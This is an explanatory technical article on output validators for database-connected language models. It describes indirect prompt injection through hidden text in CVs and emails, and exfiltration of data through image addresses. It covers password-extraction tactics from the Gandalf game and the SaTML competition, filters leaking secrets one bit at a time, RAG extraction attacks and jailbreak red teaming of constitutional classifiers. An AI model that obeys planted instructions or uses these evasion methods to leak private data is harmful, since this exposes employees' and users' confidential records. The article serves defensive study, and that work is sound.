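# Detecting forbidden content and data exfiltration in the outputs of language models connected to databases

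## How a model connected to a database works, and where its output can be checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. By itself, it has only what it learned in training and the text a user gives it. Companies therefore link models to their own data sources, such as customer databases, mailboxes, shared folders and personnel files. Such a link, called a connector, lets a model read from an outside database or service, and sometimes write to it, while answering a question.

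The same connection can leak private information, such as a colleague's salary or a password that somebody once pasted into a support ticket. One common precaution is an output validator, which is software that inspects what a model produces and passes, edits or blocks it. Some validators search for a fixed word or a pattern of digits, and others are themselves language models. How much a validator can catch depends heavily on where it is placed, because a connected model produces database queries, web requests and emails as well as the text on the screen.

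### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its human resources (HR) department, and an employee asks it how many days of leave they have left this year.

The application around the model first gathers a list of the functions the model may use. Many applications do this through a standard for connectors that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The July 2026 specification of that standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), lets the server behind a connector tailor the list to the permissions sent with each request, so an ordinary employee's assistant need not have a payroll function. The application then combines the list with the employee's question and the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and sends everything to the model.

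The model's first output is usually a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as a database query or a web fetch. Here it might name a function that reads the leave table and fill in the employee's staff number. The application, not the model, accesses the database. It reads the tool call, runs the query and adds the returned rows to the model's input, a step engineers call retrieval. The model then either writes a reply or makes another tool call. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide this process into eight stages and note that the middle ones can repeat, so a model may request a long series of queries before the employee sees a reply.

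Finally, the application sends the reply to the employee's browser, which turns the formatting marks in the text into headings, links and pictures. Sometimes a tool sends an email or opens a web page instead. An outbound request is any network request that leaves the system, whether it comes from the employee's browser or one of the model's tools.

### A leak with no attacker

The connector needs an account to log in to the database. Suppose it uses the HR department's account, which can read the whole staff table. Every employee who talks to the assistant then has that account's rights through it. One employee asks whether her pay is typical for her grade. The model queries the salaries for that grade, gets eleven rows with names attached, and replies that she earns slightly less than Daniel, who is on £52,000.

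Her question was fair, the query was valid, the answer was accurate, and nobody attacked the system. This case is invented, but the type is well known. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers. Its *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* describes a user who receives another user's personal data. SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* states that "AI doesn’t need to be hacked to leak confidential content." Zhang and colleagues list failures of retrieval scope and authorization among the causes of data leakage.

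A system prompt can forbid the model to reveal salaries. OWASP accepts that such an instruction can help, but warns that models may not always follow it and that an attacker may bypass it. Running each query with the permissions of the employee who asked is more reliable, because the database then does not return the salary rows and the model has nothing to leak. This works only if the permissions are correct. If somebody saved the salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open, the query is authorized and Daniel's pay still appears in the reply.

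In all these cases, the person reading the screen sees something forbidden. Exfiltration is a different harm, the transfer of data to someone who is not entitled to it, typically an outsider. The employee may get an ordinary answer about leave days while a copy of the salary table goes to a stranger's server. A validator that checks replies has a fair chance of catching forbidden content, but it may miss exfiltration because the reply may contain no sign of it.

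### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Exfiltration of this sort usually starts with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user typing the prompts. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval makes data and instructions hard to separate, so an attacker can plant text where the model is likely to fetch it, such as on a web page or in an email, without ever accessing the application.

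The weakness arises because the system prompt, the question and the retrieved records all reach the model as one sequence of text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from. Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

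Willison names three conditions which together let an attacker steal data:

- the model has access to private data;
- the model takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- the system can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data.

The HR assistant can meet all three without anyone planning it. It reads staff records and job applications. Strangers write the applications, and one applicant's CV may contain a line addressed to the assistant in white type that the recruiter cannot see. If the assistant can also open web pages or display pictures from the internet, the applicant has a way to get the records out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same structure as a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

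*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if a program confirmed that the model had carried out the harmful action and a second judge found no clue in the final reply that anything had happened. Across all scenarios, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

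These figures overstate the everyday risk in one respect, since the contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Not every harmful action was a theft either; in one scenario the assistant marked an urgent email as read. But the second judge worked much like a validator that reads only the final reply, and thousands of attacks passed its check. Most agent interfaces keep a log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

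Newer models are much harder to fool than those of 2025. In August 2026 Willison reported a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Still, if the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker can send many emails. Willison concluded that it was worth looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered wrongly.

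Willison (2026) considers outward communication by far the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. An HR assistant is of little use without private data, and it cannot process job applications without reading text written by outsiders. OpenAI also restricts outward communication in an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. The setting, described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, limits browsing to stored copies of pages, may stop ChatGPT from displaying images and switches off its agent mode. Injected text can still get in and spoil an answer. The setting tries to prevent the last step, the outbound request, but OpenAI gives no guarantee, because apps that a user leaves connected may offer another way to send data out.

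### Why a picture can carry data out

Displaying an image can send data to another server, though the industry took some time to treat it as a form of communication. A web page usually contains only a picture's address, and the browser fetches the picture from that address without a click from the reader. The address can also carry data. For example, a site that draws weather charts may accept a city name at the end of the address, and any other text could be sent the same way.

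If hidden instructions lead the model to end its reply with an image whose address contains Daniel's salary, the recruiter's browser sends the salary to the server at that address as soon as the reply appears. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker who runs the server only has to read the log. The visible part of the reply can still be an accurate summary of a CV.

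ChatGPT had this weakness by April 2023. OpenAI's first countermeasure came that December, when the application began checking with a separate service whether an image was safe before displaying it (Willison, 2023). By June 2025 Willison had listed seventeen reports of data theft by prompt injection, through images or other routes, in products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, while the models themselves continued to follow planted instructions.

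Browsers can close this route by enforcing a content security policy, a rule set by a web page that limits which sites the browser may load images and other content from. The policy is a kind of allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused. web.dev's *Content security policy* shows a browser refusing to run a script from a site that the page's policy does not name, and MDN's *CSP* gives the equivalent rule for images. The browser applies the rule mechanically, so nothing a model writes in its reply can override it.

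However, the rule lists allowed sites without restricting what data an address carries. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman, whose policy allowed images from Google's documents site. Google Forms is on the same site and stores text included in an address. One malicious email could therefore make Superhuman send the contents of dozens of other emails, including legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker owned. A content security policy also has no effect on web requests that the model's tools send from the company's servers, because those requests don't go through a browser.

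### Four places to put a check

Software can inspect data at four points along the request path: the query, the returned records, the text of the reply and the outbound request. Tools exist for all four. NeMo Guardrails, a software library from the chip maker NVIDIA, has separate checks for retrieved text, for tool calls with their arguments and results, and for replies. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the most common checks are on the user's input and the model's reply, which leaves the query and the returned records less guarded.

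A check on the query can inspect which function the model has requested, with what arguments, and on whose behalf. It can refuse any query that touches the salary column, cap the number of rows, or reject destructive commands. A leak is easiest to prevent at this point because the data has not yet left the database. However, the check cannot inspect what the query will return. A query for "notes from the last appraisal" looks innocent, but the notes may mention a salary or a medical condition. The check also cannot determine what prompted the query, which could be a recruiter's question or an instruction hidden in a CV.

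A check on the returned records examines the data before it reaches the model. It can apply redaction, which means replacing a detected item, such as a name or a link, with a placeholder. But redaction at this stage may remove details the answer will need, such as the figures on a payslip that a payroll clerk asks about. The check can also look for planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging where each document came from and flagging commands in fields that should hold plain data. Well-written instructions are hard to detect because they look like office correspondence. In one of OpenAI's examples, an injection written as a routine email about a restructuring worked half the time in testing in 2025. OpenAI reports that filters on incoming text do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary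 context.

Most people imagine an output validator as a check on the model's reply. A check at this point can read everything the user is about to read, and it can block the whole reply or redact part of it. It can also look for a canary, which is a planted fake secret, such as an employee who does not exist, whose appearance in an output proves a leak. The absence of a canary proves very little, since the leak may have involved other rows. The main weakness of checking the reply is a lack of context. The figure £52,000 is fine in a reply to Daniel and forbidden in a reply to his colleague, though the text is identical. A search for digits will also miss a number that the model has spelled out, translated or encoded. Finally, checking the reply cannot stop a leak if the model has already sent the data away with a tool call.

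A check on outbound requests can examine each request's destination and the data it carries. It works even when an attacker has fooled the model, because it does not depend on why the model made the request. OpenAI describes one such check in ChatGPT, which tries to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, then either asks the user or blocks the request. An allowlist of sites is simpler but has known gaps. OpenAI points out that many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. The browser and the model's tools also send requests by separate routes, so guarding one does not protect the other. A check on outbound requests also misses the simplest leak, in which the employee reads Daniel's salary on her own screen, because no data goes to an outsider.

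Each checkpoint lacks information that is available at another. For instance, the user's identity is available when the query is checked, but often no longer available when outbound data is checked. One way to keep such information with the data is information-flow control, which labels data by origin and permitted readers and checks the labels before each action.

### The OWASP categories

Security teams often refer to these problems by their numbers in OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications. In the 2025 list, the two entries that bear directly on output are sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) and improper output handling (LLM05). OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the second as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's outputs before they go on to other components. Its examples include a model that writes a query deleting every table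 in a database, and a web page summarizer that follows hidden instructions to send data to an attacker's server.

OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August 2026. SC Media reported that sensitive information disclosure is still second in the new edition and improper output handling has dropped to tenth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes sensitive information disclosure as a system exposing confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorized channel. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), improper output handling now also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output, which is a more general form of the image problem.

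OWASP's new ranking combines a vote among practitioners, which counts for three quarters, with a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. The two agree on sensitive information disclosure but differ widely on prompt injection, which practitioners put first and which would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare. Quiet exfiltration may also be missing from such records because the victims never find out.

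### What a 95% detection rate means

Vendors and researchers usually describe a detector with two numbers. Recall is the share of real leaks or violations that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. A detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5% sounds very good. Put it in front of an assistant that writes 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 100 contain a real leak, and the day looks like this:

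| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 5,095 alarms, of which 95 (under 2%) are real. The share is this low because the base rate of leaks is only one reply in 10,000. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a proportion *p* of replies that leak, the share of alarms that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the share depends mostly on *f*. Perfect recall would leave it just under 2%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to about 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless reply in 10,500.

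Whether 5,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on how the company handles them. If the validator blocks every flagged reply, users lose one harmless answer in 200, which is annoying but perhaps acceptable when protecting salary data. If a person spends one minute reviewing each alarm, the company needs about 85 hours of review every day to find 95 leaks.

Leaving the decision to the user seems easier, though users may approve dangerous requests out of habit. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends human approval before a model's output goes out in an external email, but OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each met one clearly dangerous command during a session of permission requests. Willison reported that only 13.6% refused it.

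A detector with 95% recall misses five leaks in every 100. If leaks happen by accident, catching the other 95 prevents most of the harm, but an attacker can vary the attempt and try again. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, fourteen tries would give better than even odds of success, and an attacker who learned from each failure would need fewer. That is why Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

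## Guarding a secret string: the Gandalf game and the 2024 capture-the-flag competition

Output validation is easiest when the validator must keep one known string, such as a password, out of every reply. Unlike a salary, which some readers may be allowed to see, the string is forbidden to everyone. Two large public tests used this setup in 2024. Players beat every defence in one and nearly every defence in the other.

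### From exact match to a second model

One password in the Gandalf game was IMPECCABLE. The simplest check, an exact match, searches the model's reply for that exact string. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses the password if the model writes it in lower case or puts spaces between the letters.

A validator can close that gap by normalizing the text first, which means converting it to one case and removing spaces and punctuation. This causes more false alarms, because this password is also an ordinary word. During tests of Gandalf, a model answering a question about a band praised the members' "impeccable musicianship", and a normalized match would block that reply. Removing spaces also creates false matches, since "the men" then contains "theme". A normalized match still misses a password that lacks a letter or is written backwards.

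A fuzzy match looks for strings that are close to the password. A common measure of closeness is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For the password IMPECCABLE, a check that allows one edit catches IMPECABLE but also flags "impeccably". Few ordinary words are that close to a random string of letters and digits, so fuzzy matching suits access keys better than dictionary words. It misses replies that translate the password, encode it as numbers or describe it as a ten-letter word for flawless.

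A second language model can catch some of these disguises. The application gives it the password, the question and the reply, and prompts it to check whether the reply reveals the password. This requires another model call, and the second model can miss leaks or block harmless replies. An attacker can also try to fool it, since it reads text that the attacker has influenced. Some replies are hard to judge, such as one that gives only the first letter, which doesn't reveal the password but makes it easier to guess. To block a whole subject, a company can instead train a classifier on examples.

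### The Gandalf game

Gandalf is a public online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. More than a million people have played it since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a controlled version that ran for just over five weeks in late 2024 and collected about 280,000 prompts from some 15,400 players.

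Each player received one of three OpenAI models at random, in one of three roles: a general chatbot, a summarizer or a chatbot that discussed only wizards. The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to keep the password secret. Players who passed both met three stronger defences in random order: a string check that ignored case and also refused any message containing certain words, such as "password" or "secret"; a second model acting as judge; and a long, detailed instruction. The final level combined all three.

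To measure how the defenses affected ordinary users, Pfister and colleagues sent the general chatbot 1,000 everyday requests and 60 borderline ones, which were harmless but written to resemble attacks. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Defence (general chatbot) | Attack sessions that failed | Everyday requests wrongly refused | Borderline requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20–38% | 0–3.2% | 0–6% |
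| String check | 43–66% | 2.4–8.7% | 24–28% |
| Second model | 15–56% | 0.3–6.5% | 2–14% |
| Long instruction | 82–93% | 0.1–5.6% | 4–20% |
| All three combined | 78–100% | 1.9–11% | 26–42% |

The rows are not a fair ranking of the defences. Only players who had beaten the short instruction reached the next three defences, and only those who had beaten all three reached the last. Pfister and colleagues also put more work into the long instruction than into the second model. They suspect the second model did poorly partly because it was the same model as the chatbot, so the same tricks worked on both.

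Successful players needed 16 to 22 prompts on average to beat the string check, against four to seven for the short instruction. The string check's false alarms came largely from the rule about words in the user's message, which would block even a request for advice on protecting a password. With the long instruction, GPT-4's typical reply to a harmless request was about 15% shorter than with no defence, even when the model did not refuse.

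When Pfister and colleagues replayed players' final prompts against the three stronger defences, all three blocked the same prompt in only 14.5% of cases, so each caught attacks that the others missed. They also calculated that closing a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks whose final, successful prompt got past every defence, because the defences had already blocked enough of those players' earlier prompts.

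Closing sessions disrupts some groups of legitimate users much more than others. If the combined defence wrongly blocks 2% of a user's requests at random, fewer than one session in a thousand would reach three blocks within ten requests. At 30%, which is plausible for an IT help desk where people ask about passwords all day, about six in ten would.

### The 2024 competition

In a capture-the-flag competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, participants could write defences as well as attack them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. Each defence had to protect six random letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. A team could write an instruction to the model, a Python filter and a prompt for a second model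 that edited or blocked the reply. Each part was limited to 512 characters.

Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted 72 defences. The organizers accepted 44 after checking that the models could still answer questions from two standard benchmarks and hold a normal conversation. This check was lenient, so the competition produced no false positive rate to compare with Gandalf's. Attackers could practise without limit on copies of the defences that held other secrets, and then had ten guesses at each real secret. They held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) succeeded. Thirty-five teams extracted at least one secret, and together they broke all 44 defences.

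All three winning defences planted decoys, fake secrets that, unlike canaries, were meant to mislead the attacker. The decoys worked until attackers noticed that the same strings kept appearing. Two of the winners also hid which letters were capitals, so an attacker who knew all six characters but not their case would have ten guesses at up to 64 possible strings. Attackers got round this by having the model describe the characters instead of printing them.

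Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 followed instructions better. According to Hestia, one of the winning teams, Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily but barely disguised it, so a filter could catch it. GPT-3.5 was harder to trick into revealing the secret, but could disguise it in more elaborate ways when it did. Both models are long out of date and the filters were limited to 512 characters, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current product would fail.

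### What a blocked reply reveals

Some teams used the filters to learn about the secret. Certain defences responded differently when a reply contained the true secret, so an attacker could confirm a candidate without using a guess. Other filters replaced every character that occurred in the secret, which revealed those characters to attackers.

A check with two possible outcomes can reveal at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the secret is one of 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities, about a million. An attacker who can make blocking depend on whether the secret is in the first half of the list can rule out half the candidates with one reply. Each further reply halves the remainder, so 20 replies leave only one. Identifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* answers, rounded up. The competition's secrets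 had six characters with 62 options each, about 57 billion combinations, so finding one takes 36 answers.

The questions have to be well chosen. Testing one candidate out of a million yields only about 0.00002 bits, because the answer is almost always no. An unreliable validator gives little protection. If one verdict in ten were wrong at random, each reply would still provide about 0.53 bits, and narrowing a million possibilities to one would take roughly 38 replies instead of 20.

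### Secrets in harmless replies

Models have become much better at refusing since 2024. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a small model to infer the secret from their replies. The attack worked best on Claude Opus 4.6, where the small model recovered a complete four-digit secret 82% of the time, compared with once in 10,000 for a blind guess.

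Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to avoidance. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid using it elsewhere, and its absence from the replies gives the attacker a clue. The trained attacker guessed 64% of Claude's digits correctly when Claude had a long confidentiality policy, but did no better than chance when Claude had a one-line instruction.

The Gandalf data weakly suggest the opposite reaction. GPT-4 used the password in 1.8% of its replies to harmless requests when it had no defence and in 5.0% when it had the long protective instruction, usually as an ordinary word in a sentence. Either reaction can reveal the secret because it makes the reply depend on it.

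String checks and judges that read for meaning miss this leak because the reply does not state or imply the number. However, the attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and can query the same model many times beforehand, and if the company's instructions name the value to protect. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no measurable leak for secrets of four or more digits. The effect was also weaker for facts about a user's life, such as health conditions. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, the trained attacker detected 14% of the facts present, compared with 8% for a judge that only read the text.

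Openly published models make the attacker's work easier. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) considers an attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that define it. That attacker can compute how likely a given reply is under each of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, without any training data.

### Limits in principle

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably judge a reply by its meaning. They distinguish syntactic rules, which depend on whether a text contains a certain pattern, from semantic rules, which depend on whether it conveys certain information. The string checks above are syntactic, and the second model applies a semantic rule.

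Their main proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible rewriting a user specifies. A forbidden sentence stays forbidden after rewriting if the reader can reverse the rewriting. But any harmless sentence could be the rewritten form of a forbidden one. For example, "Your leave request has been approved" could be an agreed code for "Daniel earns £52,000". The reply alone doesn't show which codes the reader has, so a filter that reads only the reply must allow everything or block everything to be consistent.

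Syntactic rules have the same problem, because a user can assemble forbidden information from permitted pieces. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case where the filter permits only two replies. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then extracts the information one bit at a time in separate conversations. Extracting any whole-pound salary up to £65,535 would take 16 replies. The system would be safe only if it had a single possible reply, which would make it useless.

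These worst-case results mean that a filter can't guarantee secrecy, but it can still be useful. The disguise argument assumes that the reader has arranged a code. An employee who comes across a colleague's salary by chance hasn't arranged one, so a semantic check can still prevent accidental disclosure. The argument also fails against a filter that reads the user's request as well as the reply, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, though a user could still piece information together across conversations. They noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes in complicated rewriting, but this has become less of an obstacle for attackers as models have improved and gained tools for running code.

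In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result under standard cryptographic assumptions. For any model, someone could build another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. The result is less relevant to passwords and salaries, because the proof requires a model built to deceive and harm that is difficult to recognize. They note that a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognize.

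### Rate limits and bounded leakage

A filter that can't stop every leak may still limit the total. Glukhov and colleagues recommend in *LLM Censorship* treating this as a computer security problem, with controls on who can reach which data. A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) worked out how to cap leakage in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They measure how much a reply raises an attacker's confidence in the forbidden answer, whether or not the reply looks acceptable.

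If each reply leaks at most *ε* on average, then *k* replies leak at most *kε* plus a term for the dependence between replies, which is zero if the replies are independent once the underlying truth is fixed. To enforce the average limit of *ε* per reply, the application returns the model's real answer with probability *t* = *ε*/*L*, where *L* is the most any single answer could leak, and otherwise returns an empty reply. If *L* is below *ε*, it always returns the answer. The random choice does not depend on the secret, so an empty reply reveals nothing about it, unlike a block triggered by the secret.

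If a single answer could leak one bit and the cap is 0.05 bits, the application answers 5% of questions. After 100 questions, an attacker has gained at most about five bits, which still leaves about 32,000 of the million candidates. Honest users also get only one answer in 20, so the method is tolerable only for a narrow set of sensitive questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method with this kind of guarantee makes the application less useful to honest users.

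A limit of five yes-or-no answers gives the same protection in this example, without the random silences. The limit works best when applied to something an attacker can't easily multiply, such as a staff identity rather than a free account. Limits that count only blocked replies are weaker. In experiments with questions about hazardous science, Glukhov and colleagues had a program split each forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. The attack typically took six exchanges, and the safety filter flagged on average between 0.03 and 0.34 of them, so a three-strikes rule would seldom have applied.

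### From one secret to a document store

Most companies have far more to protect than one string. An assistant may retrieve passages from thousands of documents, and the validator has to check whether a reply reveals too much of those passages. A common method is to count the word sequences that the reply shares with them.

Suppose the HR assistant retrieves this sentence: "Daniel received a final written warning for repeated lateness in March." Its 11 words form nine overlapping runs of three. A second measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In its simplest form, the score is 2*c*/(*m* + *n*), where *c* is the number of words in that series and *m* and *n* are the numbers of words in the two texts.

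| Reply | Three-word runs shared | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Records show Daniel received a final written warning for repeated lateness." | 7 of 9 | 0.82 |
| "Daniel nearly lost his job this spring because he kept arriving late." | 0 of 9 | 0.09 |

The output filter in *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of leaks from retrieval systems, replaces any reply that scores above 0.5 with a warning. It would block the first reply and pass the second, although both tell the reader about Daniel's disciplinary record. The summary passes because the only word it shares with the passage is his name. A reply of 12 words copied exactly from a 200-word passage would also pass, even if it included a salary, because the passage's length brings the score down to 0.11. The filter would block a full quotation from the company's leave policy, which anyone may read.

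Software can also compare meanings by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) measures leaks this way as well as by word overlap. This comparison would probably detect the summary of Daniel's warning. It would also flag many correct answers, because a good answer resembles the passage it came from.

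### Users who copy out the store

A user with access to the assistant may try to reconstruct its data store one question at a time. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six such attacks against four defences, using data stores that held medical conversations, company emails, a novel and an encyclopedia of Pokémon.

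Five of the attacks openly told the model to repeat what it had retrieved. A model that screened incoming questions for bad intent stopped most of these. It failed against the sixth attack, which asked questions whose wording showed no bad intent and collected the paraphrased answers. This attack obtained less text per question.

Another defence discarded retrieved passages that were not similar enough to the question. Qi and colleagues scored each attack by the share of retrieved passages that were new to the attacker. The defence cut the strongest attack's score from 60.9 to 24.0, because that attack used unnatural queries that did not closely match any passage. The score for the ordinary-looking questions rose from 24.5 to 31.3. A stricter threshold stopped nearly all the attacks but also withheld passages that honest users needed.

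In all six attacks, the model copied less when told to summarize. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries halved the success of extraction. The paper also adapts canaries to retrieval systems, but a model that rewrites a passage may leave the canary out.

Newer defences still leak some data. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports leakage rates of 0.17 on a medical dataset and 0.33 on company emails for a 2026 method that anonymizes text as it processes it. Another 2026 system blocked extraction attempts in English but leaked on 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili. According to the survey, a fall in average word overlap does not prove that users cannot extract the content.

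## Classifying forbidden subjects as the reply is written: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A validator can search for a known password as an exact string, but detailed help with making a chemical weapon has no fixed wording. Such help can run to several pages in any language, and much of its vocabulary also appears in school textbooks, so a list of banned words would either miss it or block a lot of help with schoolwork.

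Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the best-documented validators for this kind of content. They are separate models that score text for forbidden content while Claude, Anthropic's model, is answering. Anthropic built them mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its training should make it refuse.

### From written rules to training examples

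The "constitution" in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is a list of rules in ordinary English, with one part describing forbidden content and another describing allowed content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed part includes the chemistry of cooking, the properties of household cleaners and school laboratory work. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed part essential for keeping wrongful refusals down, presumably because a classifier trained without it would learn to flag chemistry in general.

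A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, then writes questions on every item in both parts and answers them. Another model discards any accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, and each new example keeps the label of the original. A model also generates new attacks, and outside contractors supply harmless text. Anthropic gets a large labelled collection without gathering real requests for weapons, and can generate a new one whenever the rules change.

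The 2025 design trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and learns to block both forbidden requests and attempts to agree on a code for the reply. Such a code defeats any filter that reads the reply alone. The output classifier reads only the reply.

### Scoring an unfinished reply

Chat applications usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. The output classifier updates its score after the model writes each token, which is a short word or part of a word. The score is the estimated probability that the complete reply will be forbidden, given the part written so far. When the score passes a threshold, the application stops the reply.

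The application can't take back a stop, so the highest score a reply reaches decides what happens to it. Suppose ten replies reach these peaks:

- four forbidden replies: 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35
- six harmless replies: 0.75, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05

| Threshold | Forbidden replies missed | Harmless replies wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
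| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

No threshold classifies all ten replies correctly, because one harmless reply scores higher than two forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals in everyday multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point.

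The threshold also affects how much the user sees before the reply is stopped. Suppose the score of a forbidden reply climbs to 0.4 during a list of materials, 0.7 during the first instruction and 0.95 during the second. A threshold of 0.25 stops the reply during the list, while a threshold of 0.9 stops it only during the second instruction. Sharma and colleagues cut replies off where the output classifier would have stopped them, and another model judged the visible part already harmful in 117 of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts (1.17%). During one test, a software bug also let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply.

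Companies that build on Claude must handle these fragments themselves. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a stopped reply arrives as a successful response with the partial text and a marker showing that it ended in a refusal. An application that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. The application could hold back every reply until the classifier has checked all of it, but users would then wait longer for the first word.

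A weapon recipe needs many details, so stopping it early removes most of its value. But a salary such as "£52,000" takes only a few tokens, and if the classifier's score rises only after the figure has appeared, the user has already seen it.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without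 safeguards would give.

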